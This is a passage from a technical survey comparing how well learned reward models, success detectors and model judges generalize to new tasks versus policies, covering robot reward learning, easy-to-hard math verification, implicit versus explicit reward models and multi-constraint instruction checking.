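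*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to Spilsbury and Ilin's idea because it builds structure into the evaluator, describing each part of a task with a verb and a noun. Policies trained with this reward lost less performance on unseen robot tasks than those trained with other methods, and did significantly worse without the verb-and-noun pattern. The experiment measured only the policies, so the evaluator's accuracy on new verb-noun pairs remains unknown.

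*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent results on BabyAI. A language model writes the reward function as a Python program. It uses successful and failed attempts to write several candidate programs, then revises them using examples they scored wrongly. Across 20 BabyAI levels, eight successful demonstrations per level were enough to produce a program that perfectly separated successes from failures in new attempts.

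A program that checks colour and object type separately would correctly judge a colour-object pair withheld from training, much as the sparse factored network does. But Sapora and colleagues did not withhold any pairs, so their result covers only new attempts at the kinds of task used in training. The failures in their test came from an untrained agent moving at random, which would rarely produce a near miss such as stopping in front of the right type of object in the wrong colour.

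Sapora and colleagues also trained policies on the learned rewards and, unlike Bahdanau and colleagues in the immovable-square test, compared them with policies trained on the true reward. A single policy trained on many tasks succeeded 92% of the time with the program's reward and 95% with the true reward. With a neural network as the evaluator, it succeeded only 31% of the time, even though that network had 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a level that Sapora and colleagues designed, in which the agent has to open a matching door, the program made no mistakes on the test attempts, but the policy succeeded only 35% of the time with the program's reward, compared with 79% with the true reward.

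## Can a learned reward teach a policy tasks that neither was trained on?

Policies have learned new errands in simulated houses and new tasks on real robots by following a learned reward. But in nearly all of these experiments, the successful policy could practise the new task or use a map, while the policy it outperformed could do neither.

Bahdanau and colleagues changed the physics of their grid world but kept the instructions. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues changed the instructions as well, and learned the reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

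### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. If a person enters several houses by different doors and always walks to the fruit bowl, a reward for being near the fruit bowl explains the routes better than a reward for turning left.

Many other rewards would explain the demonstrations too, the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. Fu and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator takes a route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward, so better routes are more likely but worse ones remain possible.

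The learner begins with an arbitrary reward function and works out the best behaviour under it. It then raises the reward where the demonstrators went more often than that behaviour would, lowers it where they went less often, and repeats the process. Each adjustment follows

Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a)

summed over all states s and actions a. Here ρ_D is how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, ρ_θ is how often the best behaviour under the current reward does, and ∇r_θ is the direction in which changing the network's parameters θ raises the reward. When the two frequencies match everywhere, the sum is zero and learning stops.

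Each adjustment to the reward function requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Fu and colleagues made this practical by dividing each house into a grid and giving the training program a complete map, so that it could calculate the best behaviour exactly. Once trained, the reward function needs only a command and the view from the agent's position.

### New errands in familiar houses

The houses have 76 layouts and contain 14 kinds of object. Commands take the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", as in "move vase to living room". The agent can step forward, turn, and pick up or drop an object. It sees in all four directions, and its images already label each pixel with a type of object, so it doesn't have to learn what a vase looks like.

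Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training. Another 236 used new combinations of objects and locations in the same houses, and 173 took place in new houses. The reward network learned from ten demonstrations per task. For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a policy with nearly the same network to copy the optimal actions, a method called behavioural cloning. They also trained a third network directly on the true rewards, which would not normally be available, to estimate the best result a learned reward could achieve. An exact planner then found the best route under each learned reward:

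| Method | Training tasks | New combinations | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward learned from true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

On new combinations, the reward learned from demonstrations retained 78% of its training success and the cloned policy retained 49%. In new houses, they retained 54% and 21%. The gap is much smaller in percentage points, with success in new houses falling 30.5 points for the learned reward and 31.8 for the policy.

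About half of the tasks were "go to" commands, which name only one thing and so can't contain a new pair of words. The "move X to Y" commands test recombination better. On those, success with the learned reward fell from 63.8% to 56.7%, retaining 89% of its level, while the cloned policy's success fell from 20.7% to 10.1%, again retaining about 49%.

### What the planner knew

The planner had information that the policy lacked, which may explain part of the evaluator's large apparent advantage in these figures. It could check the result of every action in the test house, and the learned reward at every position, before choosing a route. The cloned policy had to choose each step from its current view, with no map and no memory of earlier views. If the vase was in another room, even a policy that recognized vases perfectly would have had to guess which door to take.

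This disadvantage helps explain why the policy completed only 40.3% of its training tasks, although it had learned from the exact optimal actions. Fu and colleagues suspect it struggled because it had to connect each command with the layout of a house. Because the policy never learned to navigate reliably, its results provide little evidence about how well policies in general handle new combinations. Spilsbury and Ilin's policy, which had a separate planning network and observed the whole grid, did equally well on trained and held-out pairs.

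Fu and colleagues also replaced the planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a map. They ran it with and without "shaping", a bonus for moving to positions from which the agent can expect more reward. On new combinations, the results were:

| Source of the learned reward | Exact planner | DQN with shaping | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 51.9% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
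| True rewards | 74.1% | 58.9% | 8.3% |

With DQN alone, the reward learned from demonstrations produced a success rate less than half the cloned policy's 19.6%. Shaping raised the rate to 14.1%, but calculating the shaping bonus requires the same knowledge of the house that the planner had, which a robot in an unmapped building would lack.

Without shaping, training DQN on the true rewards barely helped, so errors in the learned reward can't be the main reason it failed. An agent acting at random almost never completes one of these tasks within the 30-step limit, so it has little to learn from. With shaping, the agent could reach the goal, and the quality of the reward made a difference of almost 45 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from demonstrations contain many small errors. These don't affect a planner as long as the largest reward is at the goal, but they may mislead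 an agent that hasn't found the goal.

The network trained on true rewards also gives the clearest measure of how well the evaluator generalized. Because the exact planner adds no errors, the fall from 86.1% to 74.1% must come from the learned reward or from ambiguous commands, such as "go to the bed" in a house with two beds. On "move X to Y" tasks, success fell only from 87.0% to 82.5%, so this kind of network can judge new object-location pairs quite well when its labels are accurate. Much of the shortfall in the main experiment came from having to infer the reward from behaviour. One common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

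Success on training tasks did not reliably predict which reward would transfer. Fu and colleagues trained another evaluator to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, using the same exact-planning method. Its success rate matched that of the inverse reinforcement learning reward on training tasks, at 66.9%, and nearly matched it on new combinations, at 49.8%. In new houses, its success rate was 28.3%, compared with 36.4% for the inverse reinforcement learning reward.

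A planner can also work without being given the true dynamics. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* plans using its success classifier and a model of the robot's surroundings learned from recorded data. With a pretrained language model, its system could follow natural-language commands after training on synthetic ones, which tests new wording more than new combinations.

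### Transferring the reward or the policy

A later experiment compared these two options on a robot arm that had to reach a point in space. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning gives high rewards close to the demonstrated paths and almost none elsewhere, so an agent that starts far from those paths gets little guidance. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, measures how far its actions differ from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. The policy explores as it trains, so the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrations too.

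During training, the goals lay within a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. For the tests, Szot and colleagues widened it to 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55 metres. They either moved the trained policy to the new setting unchanged, or moved only the reward and used it to train a new policy there:

| What was transferred | 0.25 m | 0.4 m | 0.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
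| AIRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| AIRL policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Cloned policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

With AIRL, an older adversarial method, the reward transferred much better than the policy to the middle setting but slightly worse to the hardest one. The reward's advantage therefore depends on how it was learned and how far the new setting is from the old. The experiment used no language, and its new goals were farther away rather than new combinations of familiar parts. Also, only the policies trained on the transferred reward had training in the test setting.

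That extra training can be substantial. In a simpler task, where a point had to move to the centre of a plane, Szot and colleagues gave each new policy 5 million steps of practice, as many as they had used to learn the reward. The BC-IRL policy ended an average distance of 0.04 from the goal, and the AIRL policy 0.53. With 15 million steps, the AIRL policy came within 0.08, which suggests that a poor reward can still teach the task if the policy gets much more practice.

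### Teaching robots from a sentence

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, applied the idea to robots that receive a new instruction and no demonstration of it. Their reward model watches a video of an attempt and estimates how much of the task is complete. Halfway through a successful demonstration, for example, the correct answer is 0.5. To make the model attend to the instruction, they also pair instructions with videos of other tasks, for which the correct answer is always zero. With z for the instruction and o_1:t for the first t of T frames, the training error is

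Σ (R(o_1:t, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′_1:t, z)²

where o′ is the mismatched video. A model trained only on successes might still give high scores to failures, so Zhang and colleagues play parts of the demonstrations backwards. A robot that has just grasped a cup then appears to drop it, and the correct score falls.

Next, they label the demonstrations with the model's rewards and train a policy on the labeled data. Given a new instruction, the policy attempts it repeatedly and learns from the reward model's scores, plus a success bonus that the reward model does not supply. In the hardware experiments, a person watched for success and reset the scene after each attempt.

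In Meta-World, a robot-arm simulator, the researchers trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and tested policies on eight others. Before practice, the policy almost never succeeded on the new tasks. After 100,000 steps of practice with the learned reward, it succeeded 79% of the time. With the success bonus alone, its success rate stayed near zero, so practice by itself doesn't explain the improvement.

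Only some of the eight tasks were recombinations. Closing a window combines parts of two training tasks, opening a window and closing a drawer, but sweeping an object into a hole is not a recombination of this kind. The 79% figure covers both kinds of task. The reward model also learned from about 356,000 robot recordings that the policy did not use. Without them, the correlation between its scores and progress through unseen tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.67. The policy's near-zero result comes from a true zero-shot test, but no score for the reward model measures the same thing.

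On a pair of inexpensive real robot arms, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of the tasks were deliberately familiar. Two more, "open the red trash bin" and "put the orange cup on the red plate", also appear in the paper's list of training tasks, with only the clutter or the position of the plate changed. The fifth used a new description, "fruit-colored object". The experiment therefore mainly tests new scenes and provides very little evidence about new combinations of words.

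Zhang and colleagues also found that a policy's success before practice strongly predicted how well it would learn. The reward did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task, partly because their training method kept the policy close to its original behaviour. This limitation matters for held-out combinations, where a policy may confidently go to the wrong object.

### Robot reward models in 2026

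Newer reward models start from large vision-language models. Many learn from failed attempts or artificial negatives as well as successes, as *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes in its overview of the field. Two of them have taught real robots:

| Reward model and task | Before practice | After practice | After practice with another reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, moving a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | 75% (human) |
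| RoboReward, opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% (human) |
| Robometer, one-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% (RoboReward) |
| Robometer, two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% (RoboReward) |

RoboReward's errors lowered the policy's score on moving the monkey by 25 points compared with human rewards. None of the test descriptions in *RoboReward* appear in its training data, but some introduce new words, scenes or actions, while others may recombine familiar ones. Removing the artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error on these tests from 0.85 to 1.45 on a five-point scale.

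When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used RoboReward in their laboratory for *Robometer*, it often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Their own model also learns to compare two attempts at the same instruction, so it can use failed attempts that nobody has scored.

In a smaller test, Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and tested them on a fifth. They measured how well each version ranked successes above failures, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. The version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.63. Adding comparisons to the training raised the score to 0.74, and adding failed attempts as well raised it to 0.92. The fifth set contained new tasks but did not isolate new combinations.

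Neither paper tested a policy zero-shot after training it on the same data as the reward model. Each policy had learned from a single robot dataset, while the reward models had learned from much broader collections. The scores before practice therefore show where the robot started, but they aren't a fair measure of how well policies generalize.

Other evaluators involve no robot training. *TOPReward* (2026) takes its reward from the probability that a pretrained vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. Weighting the training examples by these rewards raised success on one real task from seven attempts in ten to ten in ten. The model's original training data are unknown, so it is hard to say which instruction combinations are new to it.

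Specialized training may also help less on new tasks than on familiar ones. Chen's success detector, RoboJev, started from a general vision-language model. Robot training raised its balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% across its test attempts, most of them at familiar tasks. The training made little difference on the 80 attempts at two tasks it had not included, unclipping a cable and inserting a ring (91.3% before, 92.5% after). In laboratories absent from the training, accuracy was 79.4% before and 78.2% after. The two tasks were new tasks, not new combinations of familiar ones, and Chen did not train or test a policy.

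### The same experience in a critic or a policy

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison, because neither the policy nor the evaluator practised the test tasks. The researchers started with a robot policy that succeeded on about 30% of simulated tasks that involved picking up household objects. The policy attempted up to 144 such tasks, and the researchers used the results in three ways. The first method trained the policy further on its successful attempts. The second left the policy unchanged and trained a critic, an evaluator that predicts how much reward will follow from an action, to choose among 32 proposed actions. The third trained the policy to produce actions that the critic scored highly.

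With enough training tasks, the two methods that used a critic improved on the original policy by up to 58 points for familiar objects in new scenes and by up to 39 points for new objects. Copying successful attempts helped much less, and with 64 training tasks it lowered success on new objects by 10.6 points. On wine bottles, one of the new objects, the unchanged policy with a critic succeeded about 44% of the time, while both methods that altered the policy did worse than the original.

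The critic's advantage may come partly from learning from failures as well as successes, since the copying method used only successes. Using the critic to choose actions also left the policy's earlier training intact, so part of its lead on wine bottles may also come from not forgetting. Training the policy on the critic's scores worked better overall than using the critic to choose actions. A policy can therefore carry the improvement to new objects itself if it learns from the right signal, which is evidence against critics having an inherent advantage over policies.

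The test objects were again new, such as a knife after training on ladles, pots and cups. Transfer was better between objects that the robot grips in similar ways. On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more, the methods did not improve performance on unseen tasks and differed only in how much the robot forgot.

### Recombination tests without an evaluator

Robot researchers test new instruction combinations, but mostly on policies alone. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, the policy failed on new pairings of object and region because the arm no longer reliably approached the named object. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports a better result for an agent that writes its own control programs. The agent had not trained on the benchmark's training data, so tasks with templates from that data were as new to it as the others. It completed 26.3% of the multi-step household tasks whose templates were in the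 data and 28.1% of those whose templates were not.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) uses a real robot arm, four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. The demonstrations show each cube going onto the plate of its own colour, and the test covers the other 12 pairings, such as the blue cube on the green plate. A policy could learn every demonstrated task by reading only one of the two colour words. A success detector trained on the same recordings could also rely on one colour word, and testing it on the 12 new pairings would show whether it does so less often than the policy.

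## Do language-model reward models keep working on unfamiliar and harder tasks?

Reward models for language models often keep part of their accuracy on harder problems and unfamiliar subjects, but there is little evidence that they keep more than policies do. Most of the tests change a task's difficulty or subject rather than combining familiar parts in a new way.

A harder algebra problem may need more steps than any problem in training, a theorem that never appeared in training, or familiar techniques in an unfamiliar order. Only the last of these tests composition, and a difficulty rating doesn't show which of the three made the problem harder. A change of domain, such as from chat to code, usually brings in new content too.

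Tests on harder problems or new subjects can still expose shortcuts, such as a learned preference for long or fluent answers, that would probably also mislead a reward model on new combinations. Success on these tests is weaker evidence about new combinations, because a reward model can do well on harder problems without recombining anything.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, while a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. If two mistakes in a solution cancel out, an outcome reward model learns to accept the solution because its final answer is right, but a process reward model learns to mark down the faulty steps. People can label the steps, as in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions, or a program can label them by continuing each partial solution many times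 and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used both kinds to test whether evaluators trained on easy problems can supervise harder ones. Their problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The models trained on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, but received only the questions at levels 4 and 5. Generators and reward models both started from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Current models are far stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later papers still cite the study as evidence that reward models generalize to harder problems when generators may not.

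One of its findings suggests how an outcome reward model could transfer. The model's predictions agreed more closely with a process reward model's predictions than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to recognize sound steps, which is easier than working out the answer, and many of those steps also occur in harder problems.

### Easy training and hard tests

Sun and colleagues first used the reward models to choose among a generator's solutions. In weighted voting, each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. In one problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the task is to find the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36 metres, got 139 votes, and the correct answer, 10 metres, got 99. After weighting, the correct answer won by 23.7 to 11.3.

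Weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting, especially on hard problems. The best system chose among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 34-billion-parameter generator and got 52.5% of the whole test right. Majority voting over 256 solutions from a generator of the same size trained on easy problems reached 46.0%. Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

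The generators' own scores don't support this conclusion, because training only on easy problems cost them very little:

| Generator, training solutions and test | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K, all problems | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7B, MetaMath, all problems | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34B, PRM800K, all problems | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34B, MetaMath, all problems | 35.4% | 32.2% |
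| 7B, PRM800K, hard problems only | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| 7B, MetaMath, hard problems only | 13.7% | 14.9% |

On hard problems, the smaller generators did slightly better when they had trained only on easy ones. The study has no matching figure for the evaluators, because it never compared weighted voting by reward models trained on easy problems with weighted voting by reward models trained on all levels. The larger gain on hard problems could also arise because majority voting makes more mistakes there, leaving more for an evaluator to correct. As in other selection experiments, the evaluator added information but did not necessarily generalize further than the generator.

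A programming experiment in the same study better shows how well the evaluator itself transferred. An outcome reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter generator. On other introductory problems, random choices would have solved 19.0% and perfect choices 44.0%. The reward model's choices solved 30.0%, which is 44% of the possible improvement over random. On harder, interview-level problems, the figures were 5.3%, 18.3% and 10.7%, so the reward model did almost as well, with 42% of the possible improvement. But the generator also transferred well. With a single answer per problem, it solved 6.0% of interview-level problems after training on easy problems and 5.0% after training on all levels.

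Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains. The 7-billion-parameter policies were trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on questions of all levels. The process reward model scored their attempts, and a program also checked their final answers to the easy questions. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9% for the policy trained on PRM800K and from 14.9% to 16.0% for the one trained on MetaMath.

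Most of the PRM800K gain was possible without the reward model. Training on easy questions alone, with only the programmed check, raised accuracy on hard problems to 14.1%. The test contained about 260 hard problems, so the reward model and the extra questions together added about two correct answers. Adding harder questions could even lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues repeatedly applied DPO to the MetaMath policy's own solutions, accuracy on hard problems reached 16.0% after training on easy questions but only 10.7% after training on all questions.

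### Policies trained on easy problems

A second study from the same period found that language models can transfer from easy to hard questions without a separate evaluator. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

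If a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly without training, 50% after training on hard data and 48% after training on easy data, the easy data has given 80% of the improvement that the hard data gave. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, this share was usually between 70% and 100% on four sets of science, trivia and mathematics questions. As few as ten easy examples in the prompt could be enough, so the researchers think that easy examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has.

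The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade science examples gave 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples gave 57%. Many of the questions were also multiple-choice, and choosing from a list of answers is similar to judging them. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model, transfer looked weakest on arithmetic word problems, where the model had to write its own answer.

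Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that both earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied largely on people's ideas of difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models instead, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, and the researchers chose the values that best fit all the answers. The difficulty estimates had little relation to school grade and other human measures. The researchers then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mainly on groups of similar difficulty. On much easier or harder groups, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training.

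This criticism applies only partly to Sun and colleagues' study. Their 7-billion-parameter generator solved 28.2% of the easy problems and 12.2% of the hard ones, so the MATH levels do reflect what is hard for a model. Kordi and colleagues tested only generators, which they trained only to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) finds that training on easy examples improved results on hard ones with every method tested except this kind of imitation. A difference between an evaluator and a policy may therefore come from their training methods.

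### Finding mistakes in harder solutions

The clearest evidence about reward models on harder problems comes from tests of whether they can find mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. An evaluator has to find that step, or accept the solution if every step is correct. The process reward models available at the time generally did poorly on problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

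Zheng and colleagues also trained their own model on PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) breaks down its results:

| Test problems | First mistake found | Correct solutions accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 68.2 |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |
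| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 86.1% | 44.3 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either of them is low. From MATH to Omni-MATH, the share of correct solutions the model accepted fell by only 4 points, but the share of mistakes it found fell from 48.0% to 29.8%. Longer solutions may explain part of this decline. Flawed solutions averaged 6.8 steps on MATH and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so the model had to find the first mistake among more steps.

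Other training data can reduce the loss. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists a similar reward model trained on about 1.5 million examples, compared with 264,000 for the PRM800K model. Its combined score fell from 77.6 on MATH to 66.3 on Omni-MATH. It therefore retained 85% of its score, compared with 71% for the PRM800K model. The examples also differed in kind, so the improvement may not come from quantity alone. Neither result has a matching score for a policy trained on the same data.

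*Variation in Verification* finds a different pattern in language models prompted to judge whole solutions. As problems became harder, the models recognized fewer correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones did not change predictably. They did not have to locate the mistake, which may explain part of the difference.

The labels for outcome reward models also become less reliable on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, so an outcome reward model trained on Omni-MATH would learn to accept many flawed solutions.

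### One network, two ways of scoring

As in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, a policy's own probabilities can serve as scores for answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this method with an ordinary reward model. Both evaluators started from the same language model and learned from the same preference pairs with the same loss function. The ordinary, or explicit, reward model adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score:

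r_explicit(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the representation (a long list of numbers), and u is a list of learned weights. The brackets mean that the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The implicit reward model uses the policy's own probabilities:

r_implicit(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model before this training, and β is a fixed scale. An answer gets a high score if training has made it more probable than it was before.

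Explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar answers more accurately, as Swamy and colleagues also found. One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has the harder task of learning to generate good answers as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues prove that judging doesn't require this. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the policy's total probability of producing a correct answer satisfies

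π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)

Suppose the original model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts and exp(δ/β) is 20. The trained policy could then judge answers perfectly and still produce a correct one at most 20 times in a billion attempts, because the score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed the theorem. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easier than finding one. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit and an explicit reward model, using a one-billion-parameter language model, to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit model never produced a valid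 route when asked for one.

The large gap between checking and generating isn't evidence that checking generalizes better. The policy also failed on every network in its training data, so its performance could not get worse on the new ones.

### Changes of wording and changes of subject

Razin and colleagues' own explanation for the explicit model's advantage is that the implicit model depends more on particular words. After a small training step on a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻, the explicit model's score for a new answer changes in proportion to

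⟨h_new, h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

Training on a good answer also raises the score of its paraphrase if the network represents the two similarly. In the implicit model, however, the change in the paraphrase's score also depends on which words the two answers share, so the same training can lower it. The derivation assumes that training changes only the last layer, but the experiments trained the whole network and gave similar results.

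In one of them, explicit and implicit reward models learned to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both ranked those wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

More realistic tests gave mixed results. These are averages over six language models, and guessing would again score 50%:

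| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models trained on mathematics could rank solutions almost perfectly in the original style but hardly better than chance in another. After training on chat, however, they did better than the explicit models on mathematics and code. The explicit models were more accurate on paraphrased and translated chat answers, but the implicit models kept more of their above-chance accuracy (70%, compared with 65%).

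New combinations differ from both kinds of change because they use familiar words to express a new meaning, so depending on particular words might do little harm. The explicit model's success would depend on whether the network represents an answer that meets both requirements differently from one that meets only one. Razin and colleagues' theory takes that representation as given, and their experiments did not test it.

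### Do reward models learn to score instruction-following?

A reward model can do well on a new subject without having learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets to look for this problem. They trained LLaMA, an early open language model, to decide which of two responses follows an instruction better.

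The largest version, with 30 billion parameters, transferred surprisingly well across some very different tasks. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to 84% of questions on American history. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it got 75% of much harder ones right.

The researchers then wrote tests in which following the instruction conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. Some instructions forbade a kind of response but mentioned a $100 reward for giving it, and others asked for a wrong answer to a science question. The reward models often scored the forbidden response or the accurate answer higher. Larger models did better on new subjects but, on average, no better on these tests.

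Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models tended to favour responses that the original language model considered probable. Across the test sets, the trained 30-billion-parameter model chose the more probable response on 70% of examples, but the response that followed the instruction on only 66%. The cause is uncertain. If the reward models had learned this preference from their training examples, they should have relied on it more when it worked well on those examples, but the researchers found only a weak relationship. They suggest that training may instead draw on traits common in internet text, such as helpfulness or agreeableness.

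The requests for wrong answers come fairly close to a test of new combinations. A reward model that chooses the accurate answer treats the question as familiar and ignores the word that reverses the goal, much as an evaluator that ignores colour accepts any key. But the researchers did not check that each part of these instructions had appeared in training, and they did not test any policies. Policies may well share the weakness. Clymer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to follow instructions gave correct answers even when told to give incorrect ones.

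Other training methods helped somewhat. On the 15 shifts that the researchers selected as a benchmark, the best method looked for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates good responses from bad ones. It still performed at or barely above chance on six of the 15 shifts.

### Reward models under shift in 2026

None of the newer tests withholds combinations of skills or requirements, but they show that how a reward model produces its verdict can greatly affect how well it works on unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested evaluators that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic. An outcome reward model had an AUC of 0.762 on the style of logic it had trained on and between 0.509 and 0.577 on six new styles, where guessing gives 0.5. A process reward model had an AUC of 0.756 on the training style and between 0.559 and 0.797 on the new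 ones.

The paper's own evaluator is a generative verifier, which judges translations through the language model's usual output instead of an added scoring layer. Its AUC was 0.961 on the style it was trained on and ranged from 0.642 to 0.964 on the new ones. The incorrect translations in the public test sets were made by altering correct ones, so they may differ from the mistakes a policy makes.

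*RM-Distiller* (2026) reports a similar problem with standard reward models, which relied on superficial patterns and did badly on a test designed to expose such biases. Reward models that learned from a stronger language model's judgments did better on that test and on one that checks detailed constraints in instructions. The constraints test is more relevant to the question of new combinations, but it measures performance on unseen tasks in general.

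Generative evaluators also did better at predicting how well an unfinished solution would turn out. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a critic that reasons in words had a slightly smaller prediction error than a standard critic on familiar mathematics problems. Its advantage grew as the problems became less like those in training, and on the AIME 2024 competition problems its error was less than half the standard critic's.

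## Do model judges check combined requirements better than models meet them?

Model judges probably have an advantage when they can check each requirement separately, but no one appears to have compared the same models as writers and as judges under matched conditions. For language models, the nearest equivalent of a held-out combination is an instruction with several constraints. A model has probably seen "write three paragraphs" and "avoid the letter e" in training, but rarely both in a request about renewable energy. Researchers usually can't confirm that a combination is absent from a pretrained model's training data.

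### Four constraints and one essay

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a request for a short essay about renewable energy. The essay passes only if it meets all four constraints. It must not contain the letter "e", it must have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, it must use no word longer than eight letters, and it must include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

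A judge can check these four constraints one at a time because no check depends on the result of another. It looks for the letter, counts paragraphs and sentences, measures the longest word and searches for the three required words. The writer has to satisfy all four constraints in every sentence. Without the letter "e", the essay can't use "the" or name its subject, "renewable energy". If a draft lacks the word "carbon", the sentence that adds it may break another constraint.

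If a writer meets each of four constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all four 66% of the time. A judge's errors compound too, but they mostly cause it to reject good answers. If each of its verdicts is independently right 95% of the time, a perfect essay passes all four checks 81% of the time, while an essay that breaks one constraint passes only about 4% of the time. With 12 constraints, the judge would accept 54% of perfect answers. Real instructions can have that many constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) puts the average at 11.9 in AgentIF, a benchmark of instructions for AI agents.

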